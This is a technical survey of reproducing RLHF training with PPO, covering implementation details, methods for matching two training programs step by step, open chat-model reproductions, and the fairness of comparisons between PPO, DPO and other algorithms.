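Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, and their system worked. Their experiment shows that the whole set was enough with those models and that data, but not that every detail is required. For PPO, reward whitening is the only one they switched off to see what changed.

The replication's departures from OpenAI's setup are better evidence about what was not necessary. The trend across model sizes still appeared with fewer than half as many posts, a different tokenizer, and a PPO learning rate less than half of OpenAI's for the large model and a fifth of it for the small one. It also appeared with AdamW, apparently in PyTorch's standard form, although the 2023 team had needed TensorFlow's version of Adam to match OpenAI's early updates, so a detail can be necessary for matching a training curve without being important for getting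 a good model.

A successful rebuild doesn't confirm guesses about the original. The rebuild gave summaries without an EOS token a score of −1 and reused posts, both based on guesses about what OpenAI had done. It worked even though the second guess was wrong.

To show that a detail is necessary, a developer has to remove only that detail and run enough seeds to tell the effect from chance. The 2023 comparison of optimizers came close to doing this.

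### Later uses of the task

Reddit summarization with Pythia models has since become a standard test for new methods. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) used OpenAI's data and the 53-token limit to study when reinforcement learning beats methods that learn directly from the comparisons. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) took its fine-tuning and reward-model recipes from the 2024 rebuild. Neither paper tries to repeat the original results, and their versions of the task differ.

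*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) ran its PPO baseline with the default settings of the TRL library. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained PPO on 300,000 samples, less than a third as many as OpenAI used. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) started from ready-made Pythia policies and reward models and capped summaries at 50 tokens, which is slightly too short to fit the longest human-written summaries.

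Published win rates for PPO vary accordingly. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO won 57.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and the supervised model won 48.5%. The results table lists the human-written summaries as the opponent, but the text describes a comparison with the starting model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports that a PPO model of the same size won 70.4% of comparisons against the supervised model when judged by GPT-4, and 65.8% when scored by a separate reward model.

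A developer whose PPO run wins 60% of comparisons can't tell from these numbers whether the code has a bug. Comparing two programs' calculations one by one on the same inputs is a much more sensitive test.

### Matching two programs step by step

The method used in the 2023 replication works for any code rewrite and for moving a training program from one library to another. The order of the checks matters because an early error changes every later number.

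The first step is to run the reference program for one batch and save the prompts and responses (as token IDs, not text), the masks, the rewards, and the starting weights of every model, so both programs can use the same inputs. Setting the same seed in both programs isn't enough, because different libraries generate different random numbers from the same seed and the policies will produce different responses.

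The next step is to feed the saved tokens to both programs and compare the log-probability of every response token, under both the policy and the reference model. With 32-bit arithmetic, the values should agree to about four decimal places. If they disagree only for short prompts, the positions or the attention mask are probably wrong. If one program gives likely tokens lower probabilities and rare tokens higher ones than the other does, it may have left out a temperature below 1. Values that change when the same program runs twice suggest that dropout is on.

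The next step is to compare the rewards in the order the program computes them: the reward model's score, the KL term for each token, the sum of the two, and finally the advantages. On saved responses, the first batch would have been enough to catch a bug that Ziegler and colleagues describe. A change to their code reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy still wrote fluent text. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished.

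A small batch makes some errors easier to see. The 2023 post whitens nine rewards in TensorFlow and in PyTorch, which compute variance differently by default, and gets 0.051 and 0.139 for the first reward. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the same discrepancy would disappear after rounding.

Quantities with the same name may also be defined differently. In the sample outputs in *lm-human-preference-details*, one of OpenAI's descriptive continuations has a score of 3.29, a KL divergence of 11.87 and a total of 1.51, which implies a KL coefficient of 0.15. A continuation from the rewrite has a score of 4.89, a divergence of 10.19 and a total of 1.09, which implies 0.37. The KL controller may have raised the coefficient by then, or OpenAI's log may always use the starting value. Either way, comparing the totals directly would be misleading.

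Once the advantages agree and every probability ratio starts at 1, both programs can make their first updates on the saved batch. The next check compares the smallest and largest ratios, the clipped fraction, the losses, and the mean and variance of the change in log-probability. Averages alone can hide a problem. In the 2023 comparison, the wrong version of Adam made the variance of the change in log-probability more than six times too large, even though the mean ratio was 1.011, close to the 1.005 in OpenAI's program.

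The two implementations don't have to match exactly. With Adam corrected, that variance was 0.00073 in the rewrite and 0.00072 in the original, while the mean change in log-probability was still 14% lower. The team accepted this difference and went on to full runs, which agreed with the original results.

Learning curves are worth running only after the exact comparisons. Each program should generate its own responses over several seeds, and the comparison should include the KL divergence, entropy, response length and value loss as well as the reward. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, ten seeds per program give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.25 times the standard deviation across seeds. With four seeds, the difference has to be about two standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Two programs can therefore differ modestly even when their curves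 look identical, which is another reason to do the exact comparisons first.

| First point of disagreement | Where to look |
| --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities | Weights, positions, attention mask, temperature, dropout |
| Rewards | Token where the score is read, score normalization, sign of the KL term |
| Advantages | Response mask, whitening, value model's starting weights |
| First updates | Loss averaging, clipping, gradient accumulation, optimizer |
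| Learning curves only | Generation settings, seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule |

If the original training code isn't available, as with the 2020 study, a developer can load the released models and compare log-probabilities and reward scores. The developer has no reference values for the advantages and later calculations, so checking those has to rely on the paper's description and on tests with known answers. An independent implementation of the same formulas can serve as a second reference if its author did not copy the code being tested.

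## Reproducing chat-model training in the open

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many developers wanted to reproduce its training. They had less to work from than the people who rebuilt the summarizers. OpenAI had published a paper on InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and the paper describes the same three stages of training. But OpenAI did not release the code or its labelers' comparisons.

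### Why chat was harder

Outsiders did not initially know which of OpenAI's models had been trained with reinforcement learning. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) recounts that only one of the company's instruction-following models, Davinci003, turned out to have used PPO. Its predecessor already worked very well, so some people doubted that reinforcement learning mattered much.

Chat is also harder to evaluate than summarization. A judge can check a summary against the post, but a chat user may ask for help with handwriting or for a famous speech rewritten as a rap song, and no reference answer settles which of two replies is better. In the AlpacaFarm project, a crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

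PPO also needs a lot of memory because it uses a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference model. Training one weight with Adam typically takes 16 bytes (for the weight, its gradient, a 32-bit copy and Adam's two averages), while a frozen weight takes two. If all four models have seven billion parameters, the policy and value model, which are trained, need 112 GB each, and the frozen reward and reference models need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB before any text is generated, while the largest common GPUs of 2023 held 80 GB.

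Finally, nobody outside OpenAI could run the original chat-model training code. The 2023 replication of the style tasks worked because the team could compare its learning curves with those from OpenAI's code. Without such a comparison, a developer training a chat model could see the reward rise but not know whether it should have risen faster.

### AlpacaFarm: cheap labels and a working PPO

Dubois and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. They took 42,000 instructions from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford project, and used 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for collecting comparisons, 20,000 as prompts for PPO and 2,000 for validation.

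Paying people to label the 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000. To make experiments cheaper, the team also built 13 simulated labelers by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 in different ways, and flipped a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. This cost $6 per thousand comparisons. The team then measured how often each model's replies to 805 instructions beat Davinci003's:

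| Model | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Best of 1,024 responses, chosen by the reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, asked for short replies | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4, asked for short replies | 79.0% | 69.8% |

PPO's gain of about 11 points over fine-tuning with human labels is much larger than the standard error, which is less than two points. That error includes noise from the choice of instructions but not variation between training runs.

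PPO's narrow win over ChatGPT is misleading. The team had asked ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, and both the people and the simulated judges preferred longer replies. In a related test with no limit, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%. PPO had also lengthened its own replies, from an average of 278 characters to 637. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but its models could write at most 300 of those.)

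The source of the labels mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. When people judged the results, PPO won 55% of comparisons after training on human labels, 50% after training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and 43% after training on the noisy simulated labels, slightly below the win rate of the model it started from. Pushing the reward higher eventually made the replies worse with both the human labels and the noisy simulated ones, but not with the single-prompt labels.

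Dubois and colleagues based their program on OpenAI's 2019 code and credited two changes with improving training. Whitening the advantages within small minibatches made training unstable, so they whitened over the whole batch of 512 responses. They also found that starting the value model from the reward model "worked much better" than starting from the fine-tuned model, although they judged this by the reward model's score. Performance usually peaked very early. The best policy trained on the simulated labels came from step 40 of 390, after about one pass through the prompts, so the reported result depends on knowing when to stop training.

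### trlX: larger models, mostly frozen

Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used their *trlX* library to train models for Reddit summarization and chat. The chat experiment used Anthropic's public dialogues, in which people had marked the more helpful of two replies. The policies had between 160 million and 20 billion parameters. The reward model, based on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, picked the reply people preferred in 72% of test pairs. Training ran for 9,000 steps of 128 responses each, about 1.15 million in total.

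At every size, labelers preferred the PPO model to the fine-tuned model of the same size at least 60% of the time. PPO thus improved on its starting point across a wide range of sizes. The team describes its results as comparable to the original work, but Anthropic and OpenAI had compared their models with different baselines.

The team credits batches of at least 128 responses, a learning rate about a tenth of the fine-tuning rate, and dividing rewards by a running standard deviation without subtracting the mean. It is unclear how much the reward scaling helped, because the team says it "significantly improves performance" in the main text but calls it "a small boost" in the appendix. The main text also gives a KL coefficient of 0.005 and a batch size of 128, while the settings table lists 0.01 and 256. The table may describe another run, but anyone reproducing the work has to guess which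 values to use.

The program trained only eight of each model's layers and froze the rest to save memory. The policy and the reference model can then share the frozen layers, which saved nearly half the memory for the larger models in a simpler test. Freezing also affected training by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, in some cases close enough that the team could drop the KL penalty.

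In this setup, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's drop in score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, which complicates the usual account of how RLHF harms a model. The pretrained model scored 15.1%, compared with 2.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.0% after PPO. When Havrilla and colleagues applied PPO directly to the pretrained model, it scored 14.9%.

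### DeepSpeed-Chat, StackLLaMA and OpenRLHF

Other projects focused on making the training feasible. DeepSpeed (2023), Microsoft's software project for training large models, announced DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a single script that runs all three stages, using Meta's OPT models as policies and a 350-million-parameter OPT as the reward model. The reinforcement-learning stage for a 13-billion-parameter policy took nine hours on eight GPUs and cost $290. This short run made one pass over about 132,000 prompts, with replies of 256 tokens.

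Most of the engineering went into switching quickly between generation and training. The team estimated that generation was only about 20% of the computation, but it could take much of the time because the model has to run once for every new token.

DeepSpeed-Chat followed InstructGPT closely. It mixed ordinary text prediction into the PPO loss to keep the model from losing what it learned in pretraining, and it kept a running average of the policy's weights as a candidate for the final model. Most other projects left out these two features. But the paper's only evidence of quality is a short sample conversation about Microsoft, with no win rates, benchmark scores or reward curves. It shows that the pipeline ran quickly, but not whether a 350-million-parameter reward model can usefully guide a policy 37 times its size.

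In 2023, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues released StackLLaMA, a LLaMA model tuned with reinforcement learning to answer Stack Exchange questions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* cites it for the observation that such training often fails repeatedly.

OpenRLHF, another library for large-scale training, followed in 2024, again with fast generation as a main goal. Because it is a tool rather than an attempt to reproduce a particular model, its influence is easiest to see in the projects that adopted its settings. For example, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trained Phi and Llama models with mostly OpenRLHF defaults.

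### What "Secrets of RLHF" tested

The most detailed open study of PPO for chat came from Fudan University and ByteDance in July 2023. The team fine-tuned a Chinese version of LLaMA 7B on a million instruction examples and hired annotators to compare 39,000 pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. For English, it trained a reward model on 160,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons. It then ran PPO on 20,000 ordinary requests and 8,000 that tested harmlessness.

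The reward model's accuracy hardly improved after the first 200 of its 1,000 training steps, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version. The finished reward models also made clear errors. In the test pairs where the Chinese model's scores differed most from human preferences, it gave higher scores to longer replies that contained invented facts. The English model gave lower scores to replies that honestly asked for more information.

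With plain PPO, the reward rose and the losses settled, but people and GPT-4 did not find the replies better. The policy had learned a few patterns that scored well. The team calls this pattern collapse and compared good and bad runs to find signs of it:

- The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model kept growing.
- Replies became uniformly longer.
- Perplexity fell. This is a measure of how unsure the model is of its own words, so a low value means that it has settled into fixed phrases.
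- A long tail of unusually high rewards appeared.

Length and perplexity moved in the same direction early in every run, including the stable ones, so a change in either does not by itself indicate instability. The paper gives no thresholds for these signs.

The team then varied the parts of PPO, mostly on a subset of the Chinese data:

| Component | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Training followed the same course as without it |
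| Normalizing and clipping rewards | More stable; looser limits led to higher reward and more drift |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to set |
| KL penalty on each token | Stable over long runs |
| Entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) | Could work, but failed after a 10% change to its threshold |
| Value model started from the reward model or the fine-tuned model | Similar results in the end |
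| Training the value model before PPO starts | More stable |
| PPO's clipping range | Little effect |
| Gradient clipping threshold | No clear difference |
| Policy without supervised fine-tuning | Lost much of its ability to write |

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* concludes that constraints on the policy, above all the KL penalty, are the key to stable training. *Delve into PPO*, a workshop version by Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), repeats this. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the team judged each component mainly by its training curves. One of those curves is the KL divergence, which a KL penalty will improve whatever it does to the replies. The paper also doesn't mention repeating runs with different seeds, and its authors acknowledge aiming more for stability than for the best final model.

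Anthropic had reported that its KL penalty made no significant difference. Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 and the Fudan team used 0.05, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Some of the other disagreements between projects may also have simple explanations. AlpacaFarm found the reward model a much better starting point for the value model, while the Fudan team saw a difference only early in training. AlpacaFarm's policies peaked early, so early differences mattered most to its results. The failure of PPO without fine-tuning also contrasts with trlX, where it worked for the two largest models. If trlX froze most layers in those runs too, the policy was less able to drift away from fluent language.

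### The PPO-max recipe

The team combined its preferred choices into a version that it named PPO-max. It starts the value model from the reward model and trains it before PPO begins. It keeps the buffer of old responses small, clips the value loss and the gradient, and mixes pretraining text into the policy's loss. It also changes the reward:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right) - \eta\,\text{KL}$$

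Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the running mean and standard deviation of past rewards, $\delta$ is the limit and $\eta$ is the KL coefficient.

The clipping limit can change the reward a great deal. At 0.3, one of the values the team tried, about three-quarters of the scores lie beyond the limit if they are roughly normally distributed. Most responses then get either 0.3 or −0.3, and more extreme scores bring no extra reward. The limit also determines how strict the KL penalty is. With $\eta$ at 0.05, a KL divergence of 12 gives a penalty of 0.6, which equals the full range of clipped rewards. With a limit of 3, the same penalty would be only a tenth of the range, so a reproduction needs to match both the limit and $\eta$.

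PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. In English, human judges preferred its replies to the fine-tuned model's on 62% of the harmlessness prompts and preferred the fine-tuned model's on 5%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, the split was 44% to 30%. Neither comparison shows whether PPO-max improves on plain PPO, because the fine-tuned model was trained without reinforcement learning. Comparing PPO-max with plain PPO stopped at its best point would have been more informative.

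The evaluation supports a weaker claim than the introduction, which describes the models as comparable to ChatGPT. When GPT-4 judged responses to harmlessness prompts, the English model's share of losses to ChatGPT fell from 45% to 24% and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%. The team writes that its models still lag behind ChatGPT, and it made no such comparison for helpfulness.

PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exams, and mixing in pretraining text recovered part of the loss. In trlX, by contrast, fine-tuning caused the drop, but trlX used different models and tests and trained only eight layers. The paper lists pretraining text as part of PPO-max but plots PPO-max and the version with pretraining text as separate bars, so it is unclear which model the exam result describes.

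### One name, several algorithms

Lambert observes that the popular open-source tools for RLHF vary widely in their implementation details. He lists the value model's starting weights, the normalization of rewards and advantages, the way the program estimates KL divergence, and whether the KL coefficient adjusts itself during training. The published settings of three projects from 2023 bear him out:

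| | AlpacaFarm | trlX | *Secrets of RLHF* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards | No normalization reported | Divided by running standard deviation | Normalized with running statistics, then clipped |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 with human labels | 0.005 or 0.01 | 0.05 in the main test |
| $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Policy learning rate | 10⁻⁵, falling to zero | 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ for chat | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
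| Responses per batch | 512 | 128 for chat | 128 |

All three papers call their algorithm PPO, but the highest learning rate is 20 times the lowest. The KL coefficients are hard to compare directly because, as AlpacaFarm notes, their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. With a $\lambda$ of 0.9, a prediction error has only half a percent of its original influence on the update for a token 50 positions earlier. In a 300-token reply, the final score therefore affects the updates for early tokens almost entirely through the value model, which makes the value model's starting weights more important.

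Treatment of truncated replies varies just as much. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, gives a reward of −10 to a response that doesn't end with an EOS token. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* instead overwrites the last token of a truncated response with EOS, so the reward model can score a reply cut off mid-sentence as if the policy had ended it there. The −10 reward trains the policy to finish within the length limit, whereas overwriting the token discourages truncation only if the reward model gives unfinished replies lower scores. *Tulu 3* used its rule with automatically checked answers and the other project used a learned reward, but either project could have used either rule.

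Defaults also change over time, so a library's name doesn't identify an algorithm. Between March 2025 and 2026, for example, verl switched its default from the sequence mean to the token mean. "We used the default settings" is therefore informative only with a version number. It is safer to save the complete configuration the program used, including values nobody set by hand.

### How close anyone came

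No project reproduced ChatGPT's training in the way the Hugging Face team reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code. Nobody could have confirmed a match, because no original program, dataset or training curve was available for comparison. The closest published description was of InstructGPT, a different model.

The projects showed that the general method works outside OpenAI. AlpacaFarm, trlX and the Fudan team used different models, data and versions of PPO, and in all three cases people preferred the PPO-trained model to one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. This agreement is better evidence than any single win rate, and it suggests that the gain doesn't depend on one exact set of implementation details, at least when training stops before the policy overfits to the reward model.

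Matching ChatGPT's quality was harder. The best evidence is AlpacaFarm's test without a length limit, where ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%. The gap can't be attributed to PPO details alone, because ChatGPT also had a different pretrained model and different human data, and no experiment separates their effects from those of the reinforcement learning. A team that fell short therefore couldn't tell whether its code was wrong or its base model was too weak.

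### The move to DPO and then to reasoning

Many open projects responded to the cost and fragility of PPO by avoiding reinforcement learning. The most popular alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the human comparisons themselves. Its loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

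where $h(y)$ measures how much more likely reply $y$ is under the policy than under the reference model. The other symbols are the same as in the reward model's loss and the KL penalty. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the other, measured against the reference model. DPO needs no reward model, no value model and no generation during training, which removes most of the details that had caused trouble. In AlpacaFarm's simulated comparison it scored 46.8%, the same as PPO. The team did not repeat the DPO test with human labels.

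*Tulu 3* applied PPO to problems with checkable answers and took several implementation details from earlier PPO work, including whitening the advantages and initializing the value model from a general reward model. It used the reward model for this initialization even though a program supplied the reward.

From 2025, attention moved to reproducing reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. These projects still lacked the original code and data, but they had a public base model and, unlike the chat projects of 2023, a published score to aim for on a public test with definite answers. When the DAPO team's first run fell well short of DeepSeek's score, the team knew something was missing and could measure each attempt to find it.

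## Comparing algorithms fairly

Most papers that propose an algorithm report that it beats an older one. The researchers usually run both themselves, and they know their own method better. They have tried more settings for it, fixed more of its bugs and watched more of its runs, while the older algorithm may get only a library's defaults. A results table does not show whether the new method's higher score comes from the method, the extra effort or luck.

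### What a search adds to a score

Suppose a team tries ten settings of a new method and all ten are equally good. Their scores still differ by chance, with a standard deviation σ. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of the ten lies on average 1.54σ above a typical single run. With a σ of two percentage points, the team reports a gain of about three points that does not exist. This selection effect grows slowly with the number of settings:

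| Settings tried | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average lead of the best, in σ | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

A team that tries 30 settings for its own method and three for the baseline gives its method a lead of about 1.2 standard deviations, or six points at the five-point spread between seeds that Verma measured.

Settings usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality across settings, and $c_n$ the value in the table for $n$ settings. The best score then exceeds the average by

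$$c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{c_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} + \frac{c_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The term with τ² in the numerator is the real gain from tuning, and the other term is luck. With ten settings, a τ of three points and a σ of four, the best-scoring setting appears 7.7 points better than average, of which 2.8 are real and 4.9 are luck. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and testing it on new problems removes the luck on average. The real 2.8 points remain, and they still make the comparison unfair if nobody tuned the baseline.

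Gains from better code, like gains from real tuning, persist however many times the experiment is rerun. Engstrom and colleagues found that the extras in PPO's code mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Selection also happens at the level of whole papers. Verma describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

### PPO against DPO

The best-known dispute of this kind is over PPO and DPO. By early 2024, many of the strongest open chat models had been trained with DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO's weaker results came from the algorithm or from how people ran it.

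"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" (Xu et al., 2024) started from a baseline PPO and added three choices in turn: normalizing the advantages, using a much larger batch, and updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights. With a moving reference, the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes rather than how far it moves from the starting model. Each addition helped, and the larger batch brought the biggest gains, especially in writing code, where the reward came from running the program. With all three, PPO beat DPO on both dialogue and code.

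Xu and colleagues also give a reason to expect DPO to fail on some data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain only a preference for A over B. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 for A, B and C has a ratio of 10. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899 has a ratio of 100 and therefore a lower loss, although it nearly always writes C, which nobody rated. PPO would generate C during training and score it with the reward model, but this prevents the failure only if the reward model gives C a sensible score.

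The two algorithms did not get the same tuning. For DPO, the team searched only over batch size, not the learning rate or the coefficient β. PPO got its three additions, and the team chose its checkpoints on validation data. The team could have tried two of those additions on DPO, which also has a batch size and a reference model. Without such runs, the results show that PPO had been underperforming because of how people ran it, but not how much DPO would improve if people ran it better. A version of DPO that trained on fresh responses from the policy also did better than ordinary DPO, so some of PPO's advantage may come from fresh data rather than from its loss.

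*Unpacking DPO and PPO* used stricter controls. Every run started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and both algorithms used the same labeled comparisons. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and prompts from the same dataset. The scores below are averages over six categories of tests, and the last two columns show PPO's lead in two of those categories:

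| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead | Lead in safety | Lead in truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 | 12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 2.2 |

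PPO led on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and the paper reports p < 0.05 in a paired t-test. The same test on the five per-dataset averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. The test estimates noise from how much PPO's lead varies between datasets, so it accounts for chance differences between runs. It can't distinguish a better algorithm from another advantage that PPO had on every dataset, such as better settings.

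PPO's overall lead also varies widely by category and dataset. Its average safety gain of 2.3 points comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, without which PPO trails slightly. Its gains in coding (2.9 points) and reasoning (1.3 points) are more consistent. PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain the reasoning gain.

The study comes closer to treating the two algorithms equally in tuning. It tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO. For PPO, it tried four KL coefficients and varied the batch size, the number of responses per update and the number of passes. Pilot runs for both used HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The study chose most of its datasets based on how well they worked with DPO, which should have favored DPO if it had any effect. Compute was far from equal, and PPO also learned from responses it generated during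 training, which DPO can't do.

The 0.7-point gap between PPO and DPO is about as large as the differences among the paper's PPO results. The standard PPO setup on UltraFeedback appears twice in the paper, with averages of 62.2 and 61.7. Generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut training from 60 hours to 12, but it also lowered the average from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score. The choice of dataset had a much larger effect, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

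Both studies found that PPO can beat DPO when people run it well. On chat data with equal labels, PPO's lead is small, and a somewhat worse PPO setup can erase it. Xu and colleagues found larger gaps in code, where the reward came from testing the program. Fresh responses are especially valuable in that setting because their scores are reliable.

### The case for simpler policy gradients

In the same year, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF. They favor REINFORCE, which treats a whole response as one action and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be as simple as the average of all past rewards. An extension called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) generates $k$ responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

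$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of all $k$ responses. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. Apart from a constant factor, this is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama and Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summarization, with learned rewards. They report that basic policy gradient beat PPO in win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset, and that RLOO beat PPO, DPO and a method that fine-tunes on the best-scoring responses.

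The models and data were the same for each algorithm, but equal tuning is harder to define. PPO has settings that REINFORCE lacks, including λ, the clipping range and those of the value model. If each algorithm gets ten trials, PPO's have to cover more settings and are less likely to include a good combination. The sixfold range in PPO's deficit is consistent with its settings suiting some models and datasets better than others, although the algorithm's real disadvantage could vary too. The algorithms also use compute differently, because PPO has to train a value model while RLOO has to generate more responses per prompt.

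Their tests of single parts of PPO, which found the highest reward at λ = 1, are stronger evidence. But by the paper's own definition, PPO with λ = 1 uses the same advantage estimate as vanilla policy gradient. A PPO baseline with a lower λ would lose partly because of a hyperparameter that a PPO user could change. AlpacaFarm's PPO already used λ = 1.

In other comparisons too, an algorithm's name may not show which detail matters. Wan and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO in their web-search agent, changing nothing else and averaging three runs, and found that RLOO learned much more from the same number of samples. They attribute this to their RLOO making each update with responses from the current policy, whereas their GRPO reused responses from an older one. RLOO also omits GRPO's divisions by response length and standard deviation, but removing those divisions from GRPO had brought no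 clear gain. A developer can make GRPO use only current-policy responses by taking one update per batch.

The same study shows why scores from separate projects can't be used to rank algorithms. Its starting agent averaged 61.4% on ten benchmarks, against 56.6% for an earlier agent, DeepResearcher. Wan and colleagues point out that they had trained their agent for 320 steps, while DeepResearcher was trained for 34.

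### Two choices against GRPO and DAPO

*Part I* proposes an even simpler method, Lite PPO, which uses PPO's clipped loss without a value model. It subtracts the group's average reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and it averages the loss over tokens. On math problems with checked answers, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO when training the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. With the smaller model, the other two methods peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving.

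All three methods ran in the same software on the same data, which removes a large source of unfairness. DAPO discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and generates replacements, so it probably used more computation than Lite PPO over the same number of steps, even though it performed worse.

The comparison was less even in other respects. *Part I* had already tested each ingredient separately and chosen the two that worked best on these base models. It then tested the combination on the same models and the same six benchmarks. Some of the lead may therefore come from selection, and the published configuration lists only one seed. DAPO includes a higher clipping limit, which *Part I* had found to reduce accuracy on base models. DAPO was also developed on a 32-billion-parameter model with a limit of 20,480 tokens per response, while *Part I* normally used about 8,000.

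The result is good evidence that these base models don't need all of DAPO's parts. It doesn't show that DAPO is worse for the kind of model it was built for, or that either of Lite PPO's choices needs the other. For the second question, the study would need all four combinations of the two normalizations and the two averages, with everything else fixed:

| | Sequence mean | Token mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
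| Group's standard deviation | baseline | effect of averaging alone |
| Batch's standard deviation | effect of normalization alone | Lite PPO |

GRPO and DAPO can't stand in for the missing cells because they differ from Lite PPO in other ways as well.

### Noise in the test itself

Comparisons between algorithms can mislead even when training conditions are equal, because scores also depend on the random seed used in evaluation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times on each of three sets of mathematics problems, changing only that seed. On AIME 2024, the same model's score varied by up to 15 percentage points.

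The paper calls this figure a standard deviation in one place, but it is more likely the distance between the best and worst runs. For 30 independent answers, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. That maximum is still larger than most improvements papers claim, and one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

Other evaluation choices had effects of a similar size:

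| What changed | Largest change in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster (five tried, AIME 2024) | 8 points |

Published papers evaluate models with different settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed 21 models and found AIME tests with temperatures from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and between one and 64 attempts per problem. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to reach an answer will score very poorly under a 3,000-token limit.

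When recent models were tested under one standard setup, reinforcement learning on small models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason brought little or no statistically significant gain, and some reported improvements disappeared. Gains were larger when training started from base models. Supervised fine-tuning improved results more consistently, including on newer problems.

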